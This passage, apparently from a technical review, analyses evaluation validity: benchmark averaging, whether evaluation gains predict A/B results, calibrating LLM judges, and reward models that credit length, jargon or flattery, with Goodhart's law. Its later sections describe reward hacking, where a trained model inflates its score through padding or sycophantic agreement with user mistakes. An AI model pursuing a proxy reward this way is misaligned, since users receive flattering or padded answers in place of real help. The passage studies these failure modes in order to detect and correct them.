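Averaging many benchmarks reduces the errors specific to each one but not the errors they share, even if the benchmarks broadly agree about which models are best. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that combining many separate measurements should improve the estimate even if each has problems. Suppose that each benchmark's own faults typically shift a model's score by 6 points, independently of the others. The average over 20 benchmarks will then typically be off by 6/√20 = 1.3 points. But if all 20 also score the model 5 points too high because its developer trained it on their common format, the average will still be about 5 points too high.

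Kearns criticizes two of the more sophisticated ways to combine scores. Latent factor models, which psychologists use for intelligence tests, explain the correlations between scores by a few unobserved capabilities. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the main "capability" this method finds is largely a stand-in for model size. Size does affect capability, but developers already know how big their models are and want to know what else differs. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, ignore measurement error and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

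Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it more accurately than the scaling-law method did. This is good evidence that it captures something general, but weaker evidence that it captures capability, because practice that helps on every benchmark would also improve the predictions.

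Agreement between benchmarks does rule out some explanations. If a model leads on twenty benchmarks from different sources, a wrong answer key or leaked questions in one of them can't explain the lead. Large differences also tend to survive correction. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models trained with far more computation did better on both MMLU and GSM8K, before and after equal training. But newer models had also scored higher on both benchmarks than older ones trained with the same computation, and that lead disappeared from both after equal training.

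Nearly all current benchmarks could share a bias. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most of them use well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, while much real work is not like that. Models are also easiest to train on tasks that a computer can check. If this training helps less with other work, scores on all these benchmarks could rise together and overstate how much the models have improved.

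METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that ordinary benchmarks overstate models' overall capability. They don't yet show whether the benchmarks favour one model over another, because every model might be equally overrated. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same models on both kinds of task, and people would have to grade much of the work.

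## Whether a gain on an evaluation predicts a gain in use

Suppose an evaluation measures an AI system equally well before and after a change. A company rewrites its customer-support chatbot's instructions, and the share of correct replies on a test set rises by two points. The company still doesn't know whether customers will get more of their problems solved. It could find out with an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. But A/B tests take time and users, so the company would like to release some changes based on the evaluation score alone.

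Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when it is safe to ship a change based only on its evaluation score. The paper treats each change as one trial, with one effect on the score and another on users. Whether the score is enough depends on trial-level surrogacy, meaning that across many changes, effects on the score predict effects on users.

### Four kinds of validity

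People who call an evaluation "valid" can mean at least four things.

| Kind of validity | Question for the support chatbot |
|---|---|
| Output-level | Does the grader agree with people about which replies are correct? |
| Cross-system | Does the evaluation rank different models as people would? |
| Unit-level | Within one trial, does the change affect the outcome only through the score? |
| Trial-level | Across many changes, does the effect on the score predict the effect on users? |

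Developers usually check the first two. But even if a grader agreed with people about every reply, the company still wouldn't know whether more correct replies lead to more solved problems.

The third is Prentice's condition. Nobody can normally check it for this kind of evaluation, because the score is measured on test replies and the outcome is measured on users. Even if it held, a gain in score might not predict a gain in the outcome. In an example that Schultzberg constructs, the condition holds in every trial, and each change affects the outcome only through the score. Every change raises the score by 1 or 2 units, but the outcome responds differently to the score in different trials, so half of the changes raise the outcome by 1 and half lower it by 1, regardless of how much the score rose.

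The usefulness of a trial-level relation depends on its strength. In the paper's chatbot example, the outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human taking over or the customer returning within a week. On average, changes raise the score by 0.5 points (standard deviation 2) and the outcome by 0.05 points (standard deviation 0.3). The squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, and the evaluation has a standard error of 1 point.

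If the effects are normally distributed, 43% of all changes fail to help users. Among changes that raise the score by 2 points, 19% still fail to help. A company that accepts at most a 10% risk that a change fails to help should release it without an A/B test only if the score rises by at least 2.94 points. By the same rule, it can drop a change without a test if the score falls by about 3 points. The table shows how these figures differ when the relation is weaker or stronger.

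| Squared correlation of the effects | Score gain needed for release | Released on the score | Dropped on the score | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even an evaluation that explains 60% of the variation in effects on users would settle only about one decision in five.

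### Learning the relation from past changes

To estimate the relation, a company needs a log of past changes, with the effect of each on the score and on users. Both effects are estimates from limited samples. In the example, true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. True effects on users have a variance of 0.09 and the noise doubles it, so the reliability is 0.5. With enough past changes, the observed squared correlation converges to

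0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

This is attenuation again, but noise in the outcome also shrinks a correlation, although it does not bias a regression slope. A team that saw a correlation of 0.24 might abandon a useful evaluation.

If the team knows how noisy its estimates are, it can correct for this by subtracting the noise from the two observed variances and leaving the covariance unchanged. Schultzberg simulated the correction with 200 past changes, a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The correction removed most of the bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

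The correction can also make an evaluation look too good. If the team measures the score and the outcome on the same user sessions, their errors may be correlated. At an error correlation of 0.5, a true value of 0.6 looks like 0.98. The same can happen if the log contains only changes that had already passed a check on the score. The scores in the log then vary less than usual, so the subtraction removes too much. In one example, a true value of 0.6 looks like 1.

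Schultzberg also tried the method on real data for 183 headline changes, each from a separate test at Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The corrected squared correlation between effects on this rating and effects on clicks was 0.023. Noise can't explain such a weak relation, since the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. The resulting rule required a gain of 134 points before release, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change needed an A/B test.

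In this test, the model rated how informative headlines were, while the outcome was clicks. Headlines can attract clicks by hiding the point, so there was little reason to expect a strong relation between the ratings and clicks. The test shows that the rule is cautious when the relation is weak, but it provides little evidence about evaluations designed to predict the outcome.

### When the judge grades the two versions differently

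Having people grade thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so companies often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs instead. Suppose that 63% of the old chatbot's replies are correct and 65% of the new one's. The judge accepts 90% of correct replies and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones. If these rates are the same for both versions, the measured gain is slightly smaller than the real one, as with any yes-or-no outcome measured with equal error rates. But if the judge accepts only 87% of the new version's correct replies, perhaps because it penalizes their style, the new version scores lower than the old one despite being better.

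| | Replies that are correct | Accepted by an equally accurate judge | Accepted by a judge less sensitive to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 58.55% | 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Difference | +2.0 points | +1.7 points | −0.25 points |

A larger test set would not help. If the company knew only that the judge's error rates might differ by up to 3 points between the versions, the measured loss of 0.25 points would be compatible with a true effect between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

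Researchers can easily miss a difference of 3 points when they check a judge's overall agreement with people. The difference may also depend on the type of change. Switching to another model often changes the style of replies more than editing a prompt does, so the judge's errors could bias the estimated effects of model switches and leave those of prompt edits nearly correct. To measure the difference, researchers need people to grade a sample of replies from both versions, just as the saliva tests in the smoking trial had to cover both groups.

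### Calibrating a cheap judge

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, make this kind of check part of the evaluation. They used 4,961 prompts that people had written on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, and collected responses from five "policies". A policy here is a model together with its instructions:

- Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions
- the same model and instructions, run again
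- the same model with different instructions
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality responses.

A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano from April 2025, scored every response. GPT-5, from August 2025, provided the labels treated as accurate, at about 16 times the cost. The method works like the surrogate index. A curve fitted to a small labelled sample from the first policy predicts the GPT-5 label from the cheap score, and each policy's estimate is its average prediction. The curve can also use response length, because judges often favour long responses. The method adds an audit, in which the researchers get GPT-5 labels for a few responses from each of the other policies and check whether that policy's average prediction error is zero.

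With accurate labels for 5% of the sample, the method ranked 99% of pairs of policies correctly. Averaged over all the sample sizes and labelling rates, it ranked 94% correctly, compared with 91% for the raw scores. Calibration improved the ranking modestly and the estimates of each policy's quality much more. The 95% intervals from raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repeated runs, because they allowed for noise but not for bias. After calibration and a correction for the small labelled sample, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value.

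Three of the four other policies passed this check, but the deliberately unhelpful one failed. Its average prediction error was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated scores made its responses look far better than they were. Comparability failed because the calibration curve was fitted to ordinary responses, and a confusing response was usually worse than an ordinary one with the same proxy score. The policy still ranked last, but Landesberg and Narayan recommend not reporting a quality estimate for a policy that fails the check.

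Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because an audit can miss a small bias. The suggested audit is 50 to 200 responses per policy. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 responses would detect a bias of 0.02 only about one time in six, although a bias that small could determine which of two similar versions of a product is chosen. In a separate test on programming tasks, the check did find a moderate bias, an average error of −0.065 when GPT-4o mini judged its own code.

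The method also needs a labelled sample whose mix of cases matches the rest of the data. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared it with a correction based on the judge's error rates, like the one for misrecorded illness. Their method gave intervals about nine times narrower. But when one of the two answers was better in 30% of the labelled pairs and 51% of the rest, their estimate was off by 0.14, while the other correction stayed almost unbiased. Pearl's expectation that error rates carry over better between populations held here.

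These experiments test whether a cheap model can predict the grades given by an expensive one, GPT-5. The grades didn't come from people, and no user received the responses, so a company would still have to find out whether higher grades lead to better results for its customers.

### Mixing different kinds of change

Past changes are a guide to the next one only if they are of the same kind. Schultzberg gives an example with two equally common kinds of change. One lowers the score and the outcome by 3 units on average, and the other raises both by 3. Within each kind, the effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Pooling the two kinds gives a covariance of 9 and variances of 1 + 9 = 10, so the squared correlation is

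9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

The pooled score distinguishes the two kinds of change, which the team could do without an evaluation, but it doesn't help the team choose between two changes of the same kind. Similarly, if a benchmark ranks strong models above weak ones and users prefer the strong ones, its scores can correlate strongly with user preference across very different models even if the benchmark is useless for deciding whether to release a small update.

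The largest set of real comparisons shows something similar. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested an evaluation for a conversational assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the user would come back within six hours, and ran each candidate version of the assistant on the same 4,832 test cases. To predict how two versions would compare in an A/B test, they combined the classifier's score with other information available before the test, including whether both versions belonged to the same tier of model capability. After fixing the formula, they compared its predictions with eight later A/B tests, which measured users' engagement over seven days and gave 113 comparisons between versions.

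| | Firm predictions | Correct | Followed by no clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score alone | 72 | 24 | 17 | 31 |
| Combined formula | 75 | 58 | 17 | 0 |

All 31 wrong predictions came from comparisons between models of different tiers, where the classifier made only one correct prediction. The formula succeeded there mainly because it included information about the tier. Within a tier, the formula was right in 25 of 42 firm predictions and the classifier alone in 23 of 40, a difference too small to show that the formula was better.

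This is still fairly good evidence that evaluation gains can carry over to use. Within a tier, neither method predicted the wrong direction, and some of the unclear effects may have been real but too small for the A/B tests to detect. But on another set of 157 comparisons, five other evaluators in use at the company were each right in fewer than half of their firm predictions. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after the results were in. Engagement is itself a proxy, since people may return to an assistant because it helped them or because its first answer didn't work.

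*A/B Agent* (2026) reports another positive result. A language model graded proposed strategies for product experiments, and its overall grades had a correlation of 0.67 with the strategies' results in A/B tests. The grades would account for about 45% of the variation in results. But the strategies had different objectives and settings, so pooling them may have raised the correlation.

### Effects that a fixed test leaves out

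An evaluation usually tests the model rather than the whole product that people use. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a system that suggests edits as programmers type. Its developers found that their own benchmarks did not perfectly predict A/B test results. Combining two models into one and adapting the editor reduced the number of suggestions each user dismissed by 10%, but this reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Not showing ignored suggestions again, with no change to the model, reduced dismissals by 22%. A benchmark that scores only the model's output would show no gain from that change.

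*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that an evaluation on fixed prompts and an A/B test estimate different quantities, because people change what they ask when the model changes. Suppose the old model succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and the new model on 92% and 60%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the success rate rises from 65% to 76%. Now suppose users of the old model also send equal numbers of each, but users of the new one find that it can handle hard requests and make these 90% of what they send. In the A/B test, the success rate falls from 65% to about 63%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of request.

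Here the A/B test is more misleading than the evaluation. Users are probably better off, because they now get help with work they would not have tried before. An outcome such as the number of hard problems solved per user would show this benefit, which the share of successful requests hides. The company therefore has to choose its outcome as carefully as its evaluation.

### Why releasing on the score hides its failures

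Once a company starts releasing changes based on the score alone, it stops collecting the data that would show whether score gains predict gains in use. In the chatbot example, the company runs A/B tests only on changes that move the score by between about −3 and +3 points. Suppose its engineers learn to produce replies that get higher scores from the judge without solving more problems. Changes that do this will tend to have large score gains, so the company will release them untested, and the results of the remaining A/B tests will look much as they did before.

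Schultzberg simulated a company deciding which proposed changes to release. From the seventh period on, each point of true score gain beyond 2 points reduced the share of solved problems by 0.08 points. The company released about 19 of 150 proposed changes per period, and 31% of those released did not help users, although the rule was meant to keep that share below 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs.

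The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the company would have released anyway. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases this way, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began. It could then go back to testing every change. Harmful releases after the problem began fell from 59 per run to 23.

Auditing 40% of releases means auditing only between 5% and 6% of all changes, because the rule releases only about 14% of them. The audits don't have to delay a release, because the company can give the new version to most users and keep a small group on the old one. The releases to audit have to be chosen at random. If engineers audited only the releases they had doubts about, the results would not represent the others.

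### Results in users' hands

Most published evidence about AI in use does not come from logs of many changes. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which a system did well on standard tests but disappointed in practice. In one, a widely used model for predicting sepsis missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal tests. But a collection of failures is less informative than randomised trials, and it can't show how often gains carry over. Several of the cases also involve prediction tools, including the sepsis model and the health algorithm that predicted cost, although the paper is about generative AI.

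*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a trial by Bean and others (2026) of GPT-4o and other models from 2024. When given a doctor-written full description of a patient, the models identified the medical condition 95% of the time. When members of the public described the patient's situation to the same models in conversation and then had to name the condition themselves, they were right 34% of the time, no more often than people without access to the models.

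Raman and colleagues split the fall of 61 points into stages.

| Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete prompt | 95% |
| Patients write one prompt | 83% |
| Patients and model have a conversation | 64% |
| Users decide what the condition is | 34% |

A benchmark that used patients' own words and realistic conversations could have revealed the first two drops, which total 31 points. The last drop, of 30 points, depends on what people do with the answer, so measuring it requires a study with human participants. The first two drops would have been different sizes if the researchers had changed the conditions in another order.

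A gain on a test can carry over to use even when the gap between test and use is large. If users lost 61 points with every model, a model that was 3 points better on the test would also be 3 points better in use. Access to a model that scored 95% did not help people at all, however, and this is evidence against the benchmark. That is a single comparison, and a trial that gave people models of different strengths would be more useful.

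User satisfaction can mislead in the same way. In a trial by Abaluck and others (2026), which Raman and colleagues also describe, advice from a language model led health workers to rethink their diagnoses, and they viewed the notes written with its help more favourably. But they got no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

The best-known trial in software development comes from METR. According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task from their own projects, whether they could use AI. The developers worked with early-2025 tools such as Cursor Pro between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer), although the developers had expected it to speed them up.

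METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. By then, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Tasks took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more) among the new recruits. Models had improved on coding benchmarks between the trials, so the change is in the direction we would expect if those gains carried over, though both intervals include a slowdown.

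The second trial probably underestimates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. Randomising the submitted tasks can't correct for this omission. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR believes that the tools were making developers faster by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

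A trial that measures only time also misses changes in the work itself. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, was different when they could use AI. The time saved could therefore overstate or understate the benefit to the people who use the software.

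## Reward models that credit the wrong feature

Developers also use scores to train AI systems. A request for advice on a job application has no answer key, so they first train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Its scores then stand in for human judgement when they train the language model that writes the answers.

### How developers fit a reward model

People, or sometimes other AI models, see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. From many such choices, a network learns to give each answer a score r. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*:

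P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and to 88% if it is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The network is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of text.

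A reward model trained on people's choices estimates how often they choose answers with certain features, not how their choices would change if only one feature changed. If better answers tend to be longer, length helps predict the choices even if nobody cares about length. This does no harm when the scores only predict choices between ordinary answers. It becomes a problem when the scores are used to train a language model, because the model can raise its score by writing more.

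### How length earns credit

Suppose that raters judge only content, and each unit of content adds 0.5 to how much they like an answer. Content and length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The network measures content with a reliability of 0.7. Content is then a confounder, the network's measurement of it is a proxy, and length is a treatment with no effect. These values are the same as in the earlier example of residual confounding, so a linear fit gives length a weight of 0.12.

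The same fit gives the reading of content a weight of 0.30. Padding an answer by one standard deviation therefore raises its score as much as improving its content by 0.4 standard deviations. Among answers with the same content reading, the longer ones are better on average, so 0.12 is the best weight on length for predicting the choices, and more comparisons would not lower it. Real reward models are not linear and have no separate inputs for content and length, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

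*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates a similar case. A hidden variable raises both content quality and answer length, but preference depends only on content quality. A regression of preference on length and a noisy measure of content quality gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero.

Fokoué's remedy is double machine learning. It predicts both the content measure and the preference from length, subtracts these predictions from the actual values, and relates the two sets of residuals. Fokoué reports that the resulting reward model gives length a weight of about zero.

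But this procedure, as described, estimates the weight on content, not length. In the linear example above it gives 0.30, the same as the ordinary regression. To estimate the effect of length, we would have to remove the content measure from both length and preference, which gives 0.12 again because of the residual confounding. The zero seems to come from leaving length out of the final score. That is correct in the simulation, where length has no effect by construction, but with real raters it would be an assumption. With a second content measure whose errors were unrelated to everything else, the two-proxy formula would give zero without this assumption.

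Fokoué also suggests assigning answer templates at random and using them as an instrument for the effect of quality on preference. But a template also changes the format, which raters may like or dislike for its own sake, so it may not be a valid instrument for quality. Random templates would be better suited to measuring the effect of format.

### When raters do prefer longer answers

A reward model may also favour long answers because the raters do. In that case it predicts the raters' choices correctly, but those choices are an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairs of answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with safety-critical criteria. This doesn't prove that raters preferred those answers for their length, since longer answers differ in other ways too.

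If only the reward model favours padding, developers should correct the model. If raters favour it, even a perfect model of their choices will favour it, so developers need different judgements, perhaps from experts or from raters with a checklist. Developers can tell which problem they have by lengthening some answers without adding anything useful and checking whether raters and the reward model prefer the longer versions.

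### Experiments that edit one feature

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers would not isolate the effect of length, because the answers also differ in other ways, just as graduates and dropouts differ in more than schooling. It is better to change the length of an answer and score both versions. But the language models that researchers use to make these edits often change other features too.

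In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

They solve this by editing the text a second time to restore the original feature, then comparing the two edited versions. Neither has typos, and in this case both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the first letter is zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single edits and from unedited reviews became more biased, while the estimate from double edits stayed near zero.

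The method assumes that the side effects of an edit don't depend on its direction, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the feature. Correcting typos probably satisfies both assumptions. Changing the length may not, because an editor who lengthens an answer has to add something, and if that includes a useful example, the estimated effect of length includes the example's value. Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of the edits is ultimately subjective.

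When they applied the method to several leading reward models of the time, they estimated much smaller effects of length than simple comparisons had suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of those comparisons. One model, which was meant to correct several biases of another, including a bias towards length, had improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

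*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double edits and also asked people which version they preferred, with three people rating each pair. It tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs of answers for each. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three LLM judges compared them.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs. This probably exaggerates their error, because if people had no real preference between two versions, the majority vote would be random and even a perfect model would disagree with it half the time. It is more informative to compare the share of pairs in which the models favoured the edited version with the share in which humans did. These shares differed by 20.5 percentage points on average.

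The type of error varied by feature:

- **Lists.** Models strongly preferred answers formatted as lists, but so did people, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. Here the reward models were mostly right about the raters.
- **Jargon.** In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, where the content was meant to be the same, people liked jargon less, but the reward models still favoured it much more than people did. We would expect this if jargon tends to accompany expertise in ordinary answers. However, the two sets of raters may also have had different tastes.
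- **Flattery.** LLM judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' rate was close to the human one.

A developer who replaced a reward model with an LLM judge might therefore remove one bias and introduce another. The tests covered only single questions in English, and flattery may work differently over a long conversation.

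### Separating causes of preference from other features

Several recent methods try to stop reward models from using features that don't cause preference. Yang and colleagues propose one called CausalRM. They divide the information in a prompt and answer into causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal factors, such as length and flattery. An ordinary reward model uses both, and CausalRM tries to keep the non-causal factors from affecting the predicted reward.

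It does this in four steps:

1. Split the network's internal representation of the answer into two parts, and limit how much information each can hold.
2. Predict the reward from the first part only.
3. Train a second predictor to guess people's choices from the other part, while training the network to make those guesses fail.
4. Require the two parts together to reproduce the original representation, so that the network can't simply discard information.

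Yang and colleagues report that, on dialogue data like that used in training, CausalRM picked the answer people preferred in 72.3% of pairs, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On other dialogue datasets, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. The gains on maths problems were similar.

The diagram is an assumption, and the training data can't show which features belong in which part. The procedure doesn't distinguish features that cause people's preferences from features that merely predict them. Its third step removes from the second part anything that predicts people's choices. If length predicts those choices, it moves into the first part, where the reward can depend on it. The limit on information may then remove length, but only if length adds little to what the first part already contains.

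One of the paper's tests seems to conflict with this objection. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They then tested the reward models on pairs where preferred and rejected answers each had a 30% chance of starting with the phrase. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue fell by 11.4 points, but CausalRM's fell by only 1.7. If the objection were right, the phrase should have misled CausalRM too, because it strongly predicted the training choices.

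An older method, InfoRM, also limits the information available to the reward but does not split it into causal and non-causal parts. Its accuracy fell by 4.0 points, so most of the protection may come from limiting information and less from the causal diagram. The result is still useful, but a fixed phrase is much easier to separate from content than length is.

The evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average score for maths solutions hardly varied with their length, while other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. But the comparison used different solutions, not edited versions of the same one, so harder problems may have had both longer solutions and lower scores.

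In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the causes of an answer into what the prompt asks for and stylistic features unrelated to it. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, and use its error as an extra signal when training the reward model. This raised their larger model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, from 83.2% to 86.8%. They also lengthened answers and then shortened them again. The standard model scored 24.6% and theirs 48.0%, where 50% would mean no preference between the two versions.

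Lu and colleagues' diagram assumes that style is independent of the prompt, which is doubtful because a request for an essay calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. Answering the prompt more closely isn't always better either, since the right response to a harmful request may be a refusal. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and switch off the extra signal in extreme cases.

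### Back-door correction

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, study reward models that score each step of a maths solution. In their diagram, features unrelated to correctness, such as certain stock phrases, influence both how a step is written and the score that annotators give it. These features are therefore confounders, and they create a back-door path (a path between two variables through a common cause) between the step's wording and its score.

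To find these features, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes the reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They label the steps that are mathematically wrong but have high scores, and select the features that are significantly more or less active in those steps than in all others. They then set each selected feature to a range of typical values, recompute the score for each value, and average the results, weighting each value by how common it is:

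adjusted score = Σ (score with the feature set to z) · P(z).

Using the adjusted scores to choose between solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Changing randomly chosen features made almost no difference to the scores, so it matters which features are changed.

That doesn't show that the selected features are confounders. These features are part of the step being scored, so it is unclear in what sense they cause it. The method would also select a feature that usually indicates correct reasoning but is sometimes wrong, and averaging over its values would discard useful information. The improvement may come mainly from the labels, which identify the wrong steps. Preference data alone don't contain this information, so the method could be useful even if its diagram is mistaken.

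### Training on edited pairs

If researchers edit a feature themselves, they know what caused it to change. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore created extra training pairs from existing ones in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the other answer as the preferred one. After further training on these pairs, the average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the edited versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

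Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. In every new pair, the answer with the feature loses, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it, which is a mistake where the model didn't overvalue the feature in the first place.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds two kinds of answer pairs to the reward model's training data. In the first, an editor has made one answer better or worse in a way that matters. In the second, two answers appear with a question that neither addresses, and the pair is labeled a tie. Neither answer is useful, so the reward model learns from the tie to ignore their differences in style.

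In both methods, researchers know which feature they edited, apart from side effects, but they assume which answer should be preferred. A developer could instead leave that judgement to people, by padding randomly chosen answers and asking raters to compare them with others. Length is then unrelated to content in these pairs, so residual confounding disappears however badly the network measures content. The weight on length converges to the effect that length has on raters, which is zero if they don't care about it.

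The developer would have to collect many of these ratings. In the linear example, if half of the training answers had randomly assigned lengths and the rest were ordinary, the weight on length would fall from 0.12 to about 0.05. The method also works only for features that somebody thinks to vary, and as Yang and colleagues point out, anticipating every feature that a language model might exploit is hard.

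## What optimising a proxy reward does to its relation with the goal

A reward model that predicts people's choices well before training can still steer training away from the developer's goal, because training changes which answers the language model writes. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake in 1% of its answers. The reward model scores all other answers correctly but scores these 1 point above a typical answer, although the developer wants fewer of them. In a sample of 1,000 answers, it will score only about ten wrongly, so its scores will agree well with the developer's goal.

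*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) idealises training as multiplying the probability of each answer by exp(β · reward), where β measures how strongly training favours reward, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 4, an extra point multiplies the odds of an answer by e⁴, or about 55. If answers that agree with mistakes get that extra point and the other answers have similar scores, the share that agree with mistakes rises from 1% to about 36%. Comparability then fails because the scores no longer relate to the goal as they did in the old answers.

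### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

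| Mechanism | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | goal → proxy ← noise | The people with the best exam results were partly lucky, so they know less than their marks suggest. |
| Extremal | goal → proxy, but differently at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the highest readings understate the danger. |
| Causal | knowledge → grade ← teacher's alteration | A teacher raises pupils' grades by changing them, and nobody learns more. |
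| Adversarial | wild cobras → dead cobras handed in ← breeding | A government pays for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect the money. (The story may not be true.) |

The regressional mechanism affects every imperfect proxy, but its harm is limited. The other mechanisms can make further optimisation useless or harmful. For example, a reward model's training data may contain few answers longer than a page. Longer answers may be better up to that length but worse beyond it.

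### Selecting on a noisy proxy

Developers can use a reward model without any training, by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling, and it makes the regressional mechanism easy to study. Let

proxy = goal + error,

where the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy's reliability is 0.5, and answers with a proxy value of m have an average goal value of 0.5 · m.

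The top 1% of answers by proxy average 3.77 on the proxy and 1.88 on the goal, so a developer who trusted the proxy scores would expect twice the improvement that users get. Users still get better answers than they would from random selection, which averages 0 on the goal. Selecting the top 1% with a perfect measure of the goal would raise that average only to 2.67. The top 0.01% by proxy average 2.80 on the goal, so stricter selection on the proxy improves answers further.

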